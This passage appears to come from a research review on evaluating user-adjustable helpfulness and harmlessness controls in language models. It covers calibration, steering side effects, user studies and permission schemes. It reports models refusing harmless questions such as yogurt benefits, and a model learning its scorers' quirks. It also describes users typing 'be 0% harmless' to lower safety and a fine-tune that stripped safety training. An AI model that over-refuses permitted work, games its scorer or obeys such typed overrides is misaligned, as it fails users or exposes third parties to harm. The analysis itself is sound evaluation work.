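| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 (5.5 to 11.1) | 20 of 28 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.7 (4.1 to 8.7) | 14 of 28 | 13 |

The average miss is less than a third of the 20-point gap between neighbouring targets, so the four levels should usually be distinguishable on average. For sycophancy on Qwen, the scores at the four targets were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Gemma has the smallest average miss, but that average excludes the half of its targets that were out of range.

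These errors are also based on average scores over 100 replies, so an even mix of replies scoring 20 and 100 would count as hitting a target of 60 exactly. GPT-4.1-mini scored both the calibration and test replies, so the errors could be larger under another judge.

The calibration applies to one trait and one version of the model. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, reaching a score of 60 took a strength of 1.22 for "evil" but 0.61 for "hallucinating", so the same strength would give very different levels of the two traits.

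A model can move in the right direction and still end up far from the target. *ColorRef* (2026) tested language models on colour changes requested in words. With graded phrases, one model moved the colour the right way in about 99% of usable replies. But when a fixed rule chose the phrase, the result could be further from the target on average than with the bare instruction, because the change was too large. Calibrating the phrases to each model reduced the error on new colours for both models tested. Numeric instructions came close to the target, but they specified the precise change to make, which a user asking for "a bit warmer" wouldn't know.

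### Rescoring with unfamiliar reward models

A model can learn what its scorer rewards without learning the quality the scorer is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues tested this by rescoring the replies each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that none of the methods had used in training. The replies stayed the same, so any change in the ranking came from the scorers.

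MAESTRO still had the best front on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. RiC's front collapsed and fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues explain that RiC learns to reproduce replies with particular scores, so it also learns the quirks of the models that gave those scores. For example, if a scoring model gives 3 points to a certain evasive phrase, RiC learns to use that phrase in 3-point replies.

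This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The methods trained with reinforcement learning also optimised the original scorers, so they could have exploited them too. Even before the rescoring, RiC had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods compared on BeaverTails for this pair of objectives. The test does show that MAESTRO's lead was not due only to the scorers used in training.

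The rescoring also exposed a fault in one of the training scorers. On HH-RLHF, models set to high harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original harmlessness scorer rewarded these refusals, so its scores rose with the weight on harmlessness and the control appeared to work well. The unfamiliar scorer penalised them, and in the rescoring, replies got worse on both objectives as that weight increased.

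Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the clearer test because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the right response. Yet in their own example from BeaverTails, the user asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it adds a reminder to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. Many readers would find the equal-weight reply safe, so over-refusal may be affecting the BeaverTails results too.

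Two reward models can agree because they share a flaw, especially if they were trained on the same comparisons. A separate reward model used for testing should therefore be trained on different data, and people should also rate a sample of replies from several settings of the control.

### What else changes

Side effects need separate scores, because a judge scoring one attribute may ignore everything else. The judge in *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) had instructions not to assess factual correctness, and an incorrect answer could score 10 if it clearly showed the target attribute. This is a reasonable way to measure the attribute, but a control could pass the test while making the model less accurate.

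*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, the broadest recent test. It mainly covers activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The goal was to make replies express a given concept, and most methods were tested on 500 concepts. Eleven other measures covered fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and refusals of safe requests.

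The table shows results for some of the methods on the smaller model, with each quality scored from 0 to 2. LoRA here uses a separate adapter for each concept. A-PSR learns activation changes at every layer and adjusts their strength for each word. DiffMean adds the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
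|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One standard prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly but lost over four times as much relevance as the tailored prompt. Its scores on the eleven side-effect measures fell by an average of 11% of the scale on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one. For most methods with adjustable strength, stronger steering caused larger side effects. Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt, on either model, also had a larger average side effect. That average weights all measures equally, but the result held for more than 99% of weightings drawn uniformly at random.

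An average can still hide the side effect a developer cares about most. Methods ranked differently from one measure to another, and refusals of safe requests had little or no relation to most other side effects. A method that preserves fluency and knowledge could therefore still make the model refuse safe requests. Side effects also tended to be worse outside English. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared on the smaller model.

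These results apply only partly to controls in the prompt. SteerScope tested its prompts at a single strength, so it doesn't show whether side effects grow as a user raises a prompted setting. The prompts also told the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. Some of the loss of relevance therefore came from following that instruction, and raising helpfulness needn't make responses less relevant.

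Models such as CPO and MAESTRO take their settings from the prompt, but they have also had further training, which may have made them worse at every setting. Comparing one setting with another can't detect this, so the developer should compare every setting with the model as it was before that training.

### Length, averages and AI judges

A control can look more sophisticated than it is when it changes the length of replies. MAESTRO's humour scorer gives short replies higher scores, and its prompt describes humour as "keep it brief and casual", so moving weight from helpfulness to humour encourages shorter replies as well as funnier ones.

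A simple check is to build a second control that changes only the length of replies, with instructions such as "answer in about 50 words". If its scores rise and fall like those of the trained control, the trained control mostly changes length. Comparing replies of similar length at different settings also helps, but it can hide real improvements because a more helpful answer sometimes has to be longer.

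An average score can hide failures on individual prompts. If raising a setting increases the average by 2 points, every prompt might have gained 2 points, or half might have gained 6 while the other half lost 2. In the second case, the control does the opposite of what the user asked on half of the prompts. Reporting the share of prompts whose scores moved in the right direction, along with the spread of the changes, would distinguish the two cases.

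Refusals make this problem worse for harmlessness. An assistant that answers every question carefully could get the same middling average as one that refuses half the questions and answers the rest without any caution, though users would find the two very different.

AI judges are generally better suited to testing whether replies are in the right order than whether they reach a particular level. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings by models and people on a 7-point scale. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but the models exaggerated or shrank the differences between ratings. A judge that exaggerates differences could make the narrow control above look wide while still giving the correct tau. Before relying on a judge to determine whether a reply has reached level 4, a developer should compare its scores with human ratings across the whole scale.

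Single scores are also noisy. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier check of their judge, GPT-4o-mini, in which five people each rated 30 steered replies. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but neither correlation is high enough to trust a single rating.

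### A checklist for a credible report

- **Design:** the number of settings, prompts, replies per prompt and training runs, with the spread between runs.
- **Order and range:** rank correlation for each objective, the total range and the largest step between neighbouring settings.
- **Level:** for target scores, the average miss for individual replies and the share of targets out of range.
- **Front:** a plot of every setting alongside fixed, prompted and separately trained models, with the reference point and scaling for any hypervolume.
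- **Individual prompts:** the share of prompts on which the score moved the right way.
- **Scorers:** results from at least one scorer that played no part in training, and human ratings at several settings.
- **Length:** the average length at each setting, and the results of a control that changes only length.
- **Side effects:** accuracy, fluency, refusals of safe requests and compliance with harmful ones at every setting, compared with the model before training.

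## Finding out whether people can steer reliably

A benchmark sweep shows whether the model follows the setting. A user has a harder job. They have to turn a vague wish into a setting, read the reply and work out what to change next. Whether people can steer reliably therefore depends on three separate questions:

1. Does the model follow the setting?
2. Can a person find the setting that gives them what they want?
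3. Does the effect last through a conversation?

A model can follow a setting without giving the user what they wanted. For example, a user who wants a fuller answer may think the model is being too cautious and lower harmlessness when they needed to raise helpfulness. A user can also get a good reply despite a broken slider, by typing "more detail, please".

### Splitting a miss into two parts

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on the first question. They asked language models to rewrite texts and scored each text on four qualities: reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and length. They calculated all four scores with fixed formulas, so errors by an AI judge can't affect the results. The formula for reading difficulty, for instance, uses sentence length and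 syllables per word.

With each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every text becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user wants and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The **steering error** is the distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the direction of the request and a part at right angles to it. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from $z_0$ to $z^*$, then

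$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^*-\hat z)\cdot u|}{\|z^*-z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|(\hat z - z_0) - ((\hat z - z_0)\cdot u)\,u\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. The side-effect score is the sideways movement as a share of all actual movement.

Suppose we score a text only on reading difficulty and formality, and the original scores (0.3, 0.4). The user asks for a version that is harder to read but no more formal, with a target of (0.7, 0.4). The model's rewrite scores (0.6, 0.7).

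- The steering error is the distance from (0.6, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.4), which is 0.32.
- Reading difficulty rose by 0.3 when the user wanted 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- Formality rose by 0.3 when it should have stayed the same. The text moved 0.42 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes. A score of 0.71 means an angle of 45 degrees, with as much movement sideways as along the line of the request.

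The score also counts some errors that most people wouldn't call side effects. Suppose the user wants both qualities to rise by 0.3, and the model raises reading difficulty by 0.3 but doesn't change formality. The side-effect score is again 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep the same. When a request covers several qualities, a high score can therefore mean that the model changed them in the wrong proportions.

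### How well models followed rewriting requests

The main test used 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, with 32 requests for each. Every request changed three of the four qualities. A template turned the target scores into words such as "make this slightly more formal", with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Chang and colleagues grouped the results into the same bands, so that a model wasn't penalized for missing the exact number behind "slightly".

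Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a level at random for each quality. The model clearly responded to the requests, but its error was still much closer to the random result than a user would want. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, the best of any model, so in half of its rewrites the text moved further sideways than along the line of the request. Because each request covered three qualities, this score reflects both unwanted changes and requested changes made in the wrong proportions.

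Larger models came closer to making the amount of change requested. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved.

Results for reading difficulty and formality give cleaner evidence of unwanted changes. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Difficult texts are often formal, and the model seems to have learned to associate the two. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this pattern, such as "harder to read and less formal", and 0.404 for requests that followed it. A control for helpfulness and harmlessness could have the same problem, because being both more helpful and more cautious is also an unusual combination.

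Rewording the request didn't solve this. For Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt included instructions on how to make each change and omitted the instruction to leave everything else alone. Side effects remained high with every wording.

However, the models could produce better rewrites when given several attempts. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote four versions and Chang and colleagues kept the one closest to the target, its median error was 0.404, lower than the best single-attempt result from any model (0.429, from GPT-4.1). Doubling the number of versions never cut the median error by more than 0.031, so further gains took much more computation. Choosing the closest version also requires a numerical target, such as a slider setting, which an ordinary typed request lacks.

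### What reinforcement learning changed

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as the penalty. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change only one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
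|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the error by 60%, and almost all of the gain came from better calibration. Side effects appear to have become slightly worse, but the figure before training is flattering. In 13.2% of cases the untrained model had simply copied the original text, which can't cause side effects because nothing changes. If those copies all scored zero, the remaining rewrites averaged about 0.17. After training, the copying stopped and the average was 0.160, so side effects were probably about the same as before. (These scores are much lower than the 0.718 above mainly because the task is different, so the two shouldn't be compared.)

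The last row shows why a developer shouldn't train against side effects alone. Doing so nearly eliminated them, but the model's overall error was higher than before training.

Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control the two qualities independently. Before training, average side effects were 0.330 for requests that went against the usual pattern and 0.216 for requests that followed it. After training, they were almost equal, at 0.317 and 0.322. But the gap closed mostly because side effects increased for the easier requests, which followed the pattern, so this is weak evidence of better control.

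The study addresses only the first question. The requests came from templates, and no person chose a goal or judged a result. None of the models had a trained preference control like those in CPO or MAESTRO, so the findings describe how ordinary chat models respond to instructions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones did little better than the older ones on steering error, but that doesn't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

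### Personas and the room left to move

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt can change a model's apparent personality. They put one or more statements in the system prompt as principles to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." They then showed the model other statements and asked whether it would say them, yes or no. The test covered 32 traits and six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

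The index measures how far the answers moved, as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. With one statement, Llama 3 8B's answers moved an average of 0.22 towards traits and 0.56 away from them, while those of IBM's Granite 7B moved only 0.05 and 0.16. Adding statements usually strengthened the effect but sometimes weakened it for some models.

Part of the difference between directions comes from where a model starts. If a model already gives the agreeable answer 90% of the time, the index can rise by at most about 0.1 but fall by about 0.9. The index doesn't distinguish a model that responds weakly to the prompt from one that has little room left to move. Similarly, the upper half of a harmlessness slider may do very little on a model that developers have already trained heavily for safety. Developers should report the starting level alongside the change.

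Yes-or-no answers are also only a rough guide to how a model writes. Miehling and colleagues looked at some open-ended replies from Llama 3 8B. When asked whether it often starts arguments, the model denied it if the prompt included a single statement about helping people, but said it loves "to stir the pot" if the statement was about ignoring people's needs. One sentence in a prompt can therefore clearly change a reply, though a few examples don't show how reliably it does so.

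Chat products such as ChatGPT offer tone and personality settings that are similar to these personas. None of the experiments in this section tested a product setting, so they don't show how large its effect is or what else it changes. Researchers could test this by sending the same requests under every option and asking readers to match each unlabeled reply to its option. Readers who do no better than chance would be unlikely to notice the setting in use. Comparing the same replies would also show whether a friendlier tone comes with less accurate answers or fewer refusals.

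### Whether people can reach what a model can produce

Chang and colleagues assume that every target is achievable. If some combinations of qualities are impossible for a given text, even a perfect model would have some error. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by asking people to reproduce an output the model has already produced.

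They divide a user's disappointment into two gaps. Let $r$ be how much the user values an output, $r^*$ the value of the best output imaginable, $r_m^*$ the value of the best one the model can produce, and $r_h$ the value of the one the user actually gets:

$$r^* - r_h = \underbrace{(r^* - r_m^*)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_m^* - r_h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose a user would score the ideal reply 10. At the right setting, the model could write a reply the user would score 9, but the user ends up with one they score 6. The model's limits account for 1 point of the loss, and the difficulty of steering accounts for the other 3. A plot of the Pareto front shows what the model can produce, so it can look excellent even when the loss from steering is large.

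For text, Vafa and colleagues had five language models rewrite news headlines in particular styles. Sixty-two people then tried to reproduce 118 of these headlines, with five attempts each. Other people rated the results and were very satisfied only 17% of the time. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first about half the time, which is no better than chance.

Participants couldn't use words from the goal headline unless those words were also in the original. This stopped them from dictating the answer, but it also made the task harder than normal use, where a user who knows which word they want can ask for it.

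A larger experiment with ten image generators helps explain why people failed. The 277 participants made 2,770 attempts to reproduce 554 images, and raters found 60% of the results unsatisfactory. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the goal image than the first. For 54% of first attempts, raters judged that the participant's prompt described the goal image better than the image the model produced. In those cases, apparently the prompt was good enough but the model didn't follow it.

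Much of the improvement over several attempts may also have been luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the images. With as many tries as the participants had, the model achieved 52% of their improvement from first to best attempt. Tests of a slider need a similar comparison, because a user who tries five settings and keeps the best reply will usually improve on the first one even if the slider does nothing.

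Letting people choose between results worked better than asking them to describe what they wanted. In another experiment, with 500 participants, an image generator offered two variations in each round. Once the generator had been trained to suggest more useful variations, the final image was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. A language model could similarly show two replies written at different settings and ask which is closer to what the person wants.

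### Sliders compared with typed instructions

Three small studies gave people sliders for a chat model. They measured different things, and only one checked the results against a fixed goal.

That study, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, asked 12 people to match target versions of an email or an explanation, each with four required features, such as a formal tone or a manager as the audience. In one condition, participants typed instructions in an ordinary chat. In the other, they could turn phrases in their prompts into sliders, switches and menus. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced each text found an average of 3.61 required features with the widgets and 3.31 without (p = 0.036), or about one extra feature for every three texts.

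The sliders were also more responsive than typed numbers. On a scale from 1 to 7, moving a slider up one step raised an AI judge's rating by an average of 0.61, while increasing a number in the prompt by one raised it by 0.32. The ideal is 1, so both had too little effect. The study doesn't show how much the sliders themselves helped participants, because the new interface also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each control had affected and kept a history of versions.

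Participants' comments describe how they experienced miscalibration. One asked for a shorter text, hoping for half the length, and got about a fifth of the length. Another had to try a slider's maximum before they could understand its middle values. Eight of the 12 participants still preferred typing for simple, well-defined tasks.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) studied a system that chooses the sliders itself. For each request, the system samples 30 replies, finds the main ways in which the model's internal activations vary between them, and has a language model name each type of variation. Sixteen people revised five drafts with these sliders and with typed instructions.

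The sliders cut median workload from 4.8 to 1.9 on a 7-point scale and average time per task from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes. But participants' median rating of their own success was 6 with both interfaces, and the small difference in how well the text matched what they had in mind could easily be due to chance. All ratings came from the participants, so the study can't show whether the texts were equally good.

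Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt, and all of them agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust. One participant, who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, could not name that quality until the system offered a slider called "Dissonance". A test with fixed goals would miss this benefit. Participants were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 where 4 is neutral. Readers apparently notice some of the side effects that Chang and colleagues measured with formulas.

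The third study is the most useful for separating the first two questions. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, had 14 people rate their own preferences, for example between budget and luxury gifts. The participants then asked a chatbot for ideas about gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. They used four interfaces:

- a slider from −100 to 100
- a calibration step, in which they chose between pairs of replies before the chat began
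- a system that adjusted the setting from the tone of their messages
- typed instructions only

To measure the preference each reply expressed, Bo and colleagues compared the reply with sets of Yelp reviews, such as reviews of cheap and expensive places. They then calculated two correlations.

| Interface | Setting with reply | User's stated preference with reply |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
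| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Typed instructions only | no setting | 0.11 |

The first column of results shows whether replies followed the setting, and the second shows whether people got what they wanted. Calibration had almost no correlation in the first column and the highest correlation in the second. Bo and colleagues suggest that calibration often chose the wrong setting and that people made up for it by typing what they wanted. For example, one participant who ended up with a strong budget setting kept asking for designer gifts. A developer who measured only the match with users' preferences would have credited the control with results that users got by typing.

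The slider did reasonably well on both measures, but a correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation in the replies unexplained. Participants did not report significantly more satisfaction or control with any of the steered interfaces than with typing. When asked which interface they would use again, six gave the slider their highest rating, five the system that learned from messages, and three the calibration step. The study had only 14 participants, and Bo and colleagues rightly call for larger studies before anyone relies on these results.

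None of these studies had people operate a trained control for helpfulness and harmlessness. People graded CPO's replies but didn't choose the targets. The sliders in the user studies mostly changed style or matters of taste, which a reader can judge at a glance. Harmlessness is harder to judge, because a user may not recognise dangerous advice and can't tell from a refusal whether the setting or the request caused it. Success with a formality slider is therefore weak evidence that people could set harmlessness well.

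A developer could test this directly without much difficulty by generating a reply at a hidden setting, showing it to participants and asking them to find the setting that produces replies like it. One group would use a working slider, a second would use a dummy slider that has no effect, and a third would type instructions. If the people with the working slider did no better than those with the dummy, the control would be no use to them, even if it did well in a sweep. The dummy group's ratings would also show how much of the "sense of control" comes merely from having something to move. In a second task, participants would pursue their own goals, because matching a sample doesn't show whether people know what they want.

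### Keeping a setting through a conversation

The evidence on the third question is the thinnest. Chang and colleagues tested single requests, as did Miehling and colleagues. In Bo and colleagues' study, people held real conversations, with four to ten turns when they used the slider, but the published correlations pool replies from different turns, so a setting that worked at first and then faded could give the same result as one with a steady, weaker effect. Participants expected the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better than the ordinary one, but this shows only what they believed.

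The setting can also conflict with what the user types during a conversation. Bo and colleagues tested this on 30 questions with five small open models, using activation steering and added sentences that stated a preference. For the choice between budget and luxury, the added sentence significantly changed the replies of only one model, Gemma 2 9B, which they then used in the user study. With the other four, a user who set the slider to "budget" and later typed that they wanted to treat themselves might have seen little difference. A developer has to decide whether the setting or the typed message takes priority, and tell the user.

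Earlier messages can weaken a control in other ways, since the model reads them along with the new request. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests activation steering under changed conditions, including prompts with worked examples added. To pass, a control must work and leave the model useful, both with and without these changes, at one fixed strength. The results suggest that tests on unaltered prompts often miss failures. These failures matter in conversations because a user won't retune the slider every time the context changes.

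A direct test would keep one setting fixed through about 20 scripted turns and score each reply separately. The script would include a change of subject, a request that conflicts with the setting and a long pasted document. Halfway through some conversations, the developer would change the setting and compare the next replies with those from a new conversation started at the new setting. If the earlier replies keep the model closer to the old balance, a user who turns harmlessness up after a worrying answer may not get the caution they asked for.

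## Deciding who may change the harmlessness setting

In the earlier example about hunting for fun, MAESTRO listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added a legal reminder when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. The refusal was unnecessary, since hunting is legal in many places, but only the user was worse off for it.

The other end of the slider, where harmlessness has no weight, is more worrying because training then favours the fullest answer even to a dangerous request. The only restraint is whatever caution the model had before this training. Lee and colleagues let users choose the weights and set no minimum. Their sample prompt sets harmlessness to 80% and helpfulness to 20% before a question about making a bomb, and a user could swap the two numbers.

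A user who picks the wrong length or tone gets a reply they dislike and can ask again, but turning harmlessness down can lead to harm to someone who had no say in the setting. User satisfaction is a poor guide to who should have this control, because a user who wants help with hurting someone will be satisfied when they get it.

### What a slider adds for someone who wants to do harm

Guo and colleagues warn that adversarial users could steer a controllable model towards harmful content, and leave developers to decide whether to give full access. The setting had a large effect in their tests on attack prompts, where CPO's harmlessness score at the top helpfulness target was less than half its score at the top harmlessness target.

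The lower score came from a setting that left harmlessness unspecified. In the paper's example about hiding money from the police, the model gave the harmful answer when only helpfulness and honesty were set, both to 5. Locking the harmlessness control is therefore not enough if users can still raise the others. When the weights must sum to 1, raising helpfulness always lowers at least one other weight.

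One objection is that determined people already have other ways to get harmful output. For *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) needed a model that rarely refused, so they fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safety training. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 9.03 to 8.98. No permission scheme can stop people who run an open model on their own computer from doing something similar.

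But the objection is weak on a hosted service. Fine-tuning takes data, some skill and an account the provider can monitor, while a slider takes a second and is available to every user. Hiding the slider doesn't help much if the model reads its setting from the prompt, because a user can type "be 0% harmless" into the chat. The provider has to put the setting somewhere users can't change it, and train the model to ignore settings typed into the chat.

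### Which parts of harmlessness are negotiable

The 2026 position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates tradable objectives from fixed constraints, drawing on multi-objective reinforcement learning for the trade-offs and safe reinforcement learning for the constraints. The separation is sensible policy, but it doesn't settle whether harmlessness should be a tradable objective or a fixed constraint.

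Users should probably be able to change some parts of harmlessness but not others, because a single score covers very different things. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should put hard safety boundaries first when a user asks for help making a bomb, but should generally go along when a user asks to be roasted, despite a default rule against abuse. An insult that someone requests for themselves hurts nobody else. A control that lowers harmlessness for both requests would allow far more than the second user wanted.

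A minimum weight doesn't create a fixed constraint either. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the model chose A, the most harmful one, whenever the harmlessness weight was below one half. A rule that users must keep at least 40% of the weight on harmlessness would still allow A. A minimum standard has to apply to the content of each individual response, since a limit on the average lets some harmful responses through.

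### Written safety settings for approved organisations

Zhang and colleagues replace the number with a written description of what the model may and may not produce, which they call a safety config. One config, for a game studio, allows scenes of fighting with blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the studio, writes the config.
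2. The model's provider reviews it and makes any changes it considers necessary.
3. The provider puts the approved config in the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, and gives the studio its own interface to the model.
4. The studio's ordinary users work through that interface and cannot change the config.

To train a model to follow configs, Zhang and colleagues took about 40,000 prompts and had GPT-4 label which of eight risks each one raised. They paired each prompt with several configs, so that the same request was acceptable under one and forbidden under another. They then gave each candidate response a small penalty for each risk the config allowed, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for each risk the config forbade. They used these penalties to create 122,000 preference pairs for fine-tuning and DPO. As in CPO, the preferred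 response depends on the setting.

The table compares this method, CoSAlign, with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B given the config and five worked examples in its prompt. "Safe" means within the config, and GPT-4o was the judge. The new configs involve risks (weapons, drugs and sexual content) that Zhang and colleagues left out of training.

| Configs | Method | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
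| Seen in training | Prompt only | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Seen in training | CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New | Prompt only | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| New | CoSAlign | 42.8% | 8.0% |

CoSAlign roughly doubled the share of useful, permitted replies, but it also nearly tripled the share that helped with something the config forbade. Zhang and colleagues call that second share, 5% to 8% of test prompts, low. That is reasonable for a studio worried about gore, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for a rule that protects other people from serious harm.

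In a smaller test, people judged replies to 200 prompts for five realistic organisations. CoSAlign's replies were helpful and safe 77% of the time and helpful but unsafe 8% of the time (16 replies). The comparison model's figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. When human annotators replaced all of its unsafe replies with refusals, its rate of helpful but unsafe replies fell to zero.

The headline measure nevertheless puts CoSAlign ahead of the filtered model, by 0.597 to 0.580. For $n$ replies, the CoSA-Score is essentially

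$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j f_j$$

where $h_j$ is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $f_j$ is 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one. A fully helpful violation therefore cancels exactly one fully helpful permitted reply, whether the violation is a severed limb in a game or advice on hurting someone. The score is a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, so it can't show that a floor holds. Anyone checking a floor should look at the unsafe replies on their own.

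### Whether a floor holds when the setting changes

Two 2026 papers use Zhang and colleagues' test prompts to test other systems, but don't retest the CoSAlign model. One of them, *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), describes PACT, a system with a minimum level of safety that users can't lower. Its global policy covers critical risks, such as child exploitation, terrorism and weapons. A separate user policy covers everything else and sets whether the model complies with a category of request, refuses it, or redirects the user to something constructive. The model checks each request against the global policy first and applies the user policy only if it finds no critical risk.

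The most relevant test used requests that the user policy allowed but that triggered the global policy. PACT's replies were safe 99.4% of the time on Si and colleagues' own prompts, but only 83.3% of the time on Zhang and colleagues'. About 7% of requests triggered the global policy. If that share applies to the second set, the 83.3% is based on only about a dozen replies, so the true rate is very uncertain. Still, PACT gave some unsafe replies under a policy that the paper calls "non-overridable". If PACT's own detection selected the requests, the test also leaves out any critical risks that PACT missed.

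In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes the safety rules as input along with the reply. When they tested it on replies that each broke one rule, it marked 84.3% of them unsafe with that rule in place. Deleting the rule lowered this by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. Leaving a subject out of the rules is therefore very different from allowing it, and a business customer who wants an exception has to state it. The reward model also missed about one violation in six under the strict rule, so it shouldn't be the only check on a floor.

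Jiang and colleagues also used the scorer to train a model for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. With one training method, that model had the best CoSA-Score of the three they compared, although its safety score was 0.766, compared with 0.916 for a model they consider overcautious. That judgment may be right for a publisher, but the result confirms that a system can score higher on this measure by being less safe.

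### The case for giving users more control

Zhang and colleagues make a good case against applying one standard to everyone. Most Western countries allow adults to drink alcohol, while many other countries prohibit it. People who train staff to recognise harassment need examples of discriminatory language. In one of the paper's tests, the configuration for a public prosecutor allowed discussion of bias in how offenders choose victims. The ordinary model still refused to suggest why the targets in a case were all male college students of colour, while CoSAlign gave possible reasons, including a targeted hate crime.

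Over-refusal strengthens the case, because a user who can't get an answer about hunting has a legitimate complaint.

These arguments support some kinds of control better than others. A provider can identify the studio and the prosecutor's office and hold them to an agreement, but it can't do that with an anonymous user who claims to be a prosecutor. The alcohol example involves a stricter model, so nobody needs permission to reduce the minimum level of harmlessness. Asked for a story about someone opening a bar, a model trained with CoSAlign wrote about a place that serves juice, coffee and tea. Over-refusal is mostly a training fault, and the developer should fix it in the default model, because many people who have to turn harmlessness down to get ordinary questions answered will leave it down.

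Approval by organisation can also disadvantage freelance journalists and independent researchers, who may have the same need as a large company but no safety expert to write a config. A floor also imposes one company's judgement on every country where that company operates, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of whose values take priority. Both problems are reasons to keep the floor short and specific. Above it, adults should generally be able to choose the risks that fall on themselves.

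### How OpenAI and Anthropic assign permissions

Large AI companies already divide this authority, but with written rules about whose instructions count. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels of authority in the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec as root, system, developer and user. "Developer" means a business customer building on the model. Instructions at a higher level take priority. OpenAI describes a small set of hard rules that neither customers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow user and developer instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer.

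Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. A few hard constraints apply regardless of instructions. Business customers can adjust other behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and can let their users adjust some of it.

Neither document gives anyone a harmlessness number to set. A reader can check whether a single reply breaks a written rule against a particular act, but no single reply can break a setting of 0.7, because the setting describes a balance. A rule can also depend on who gave an instruction, whereas the weights in MAESTRO's prompt look the same whoever typed them.

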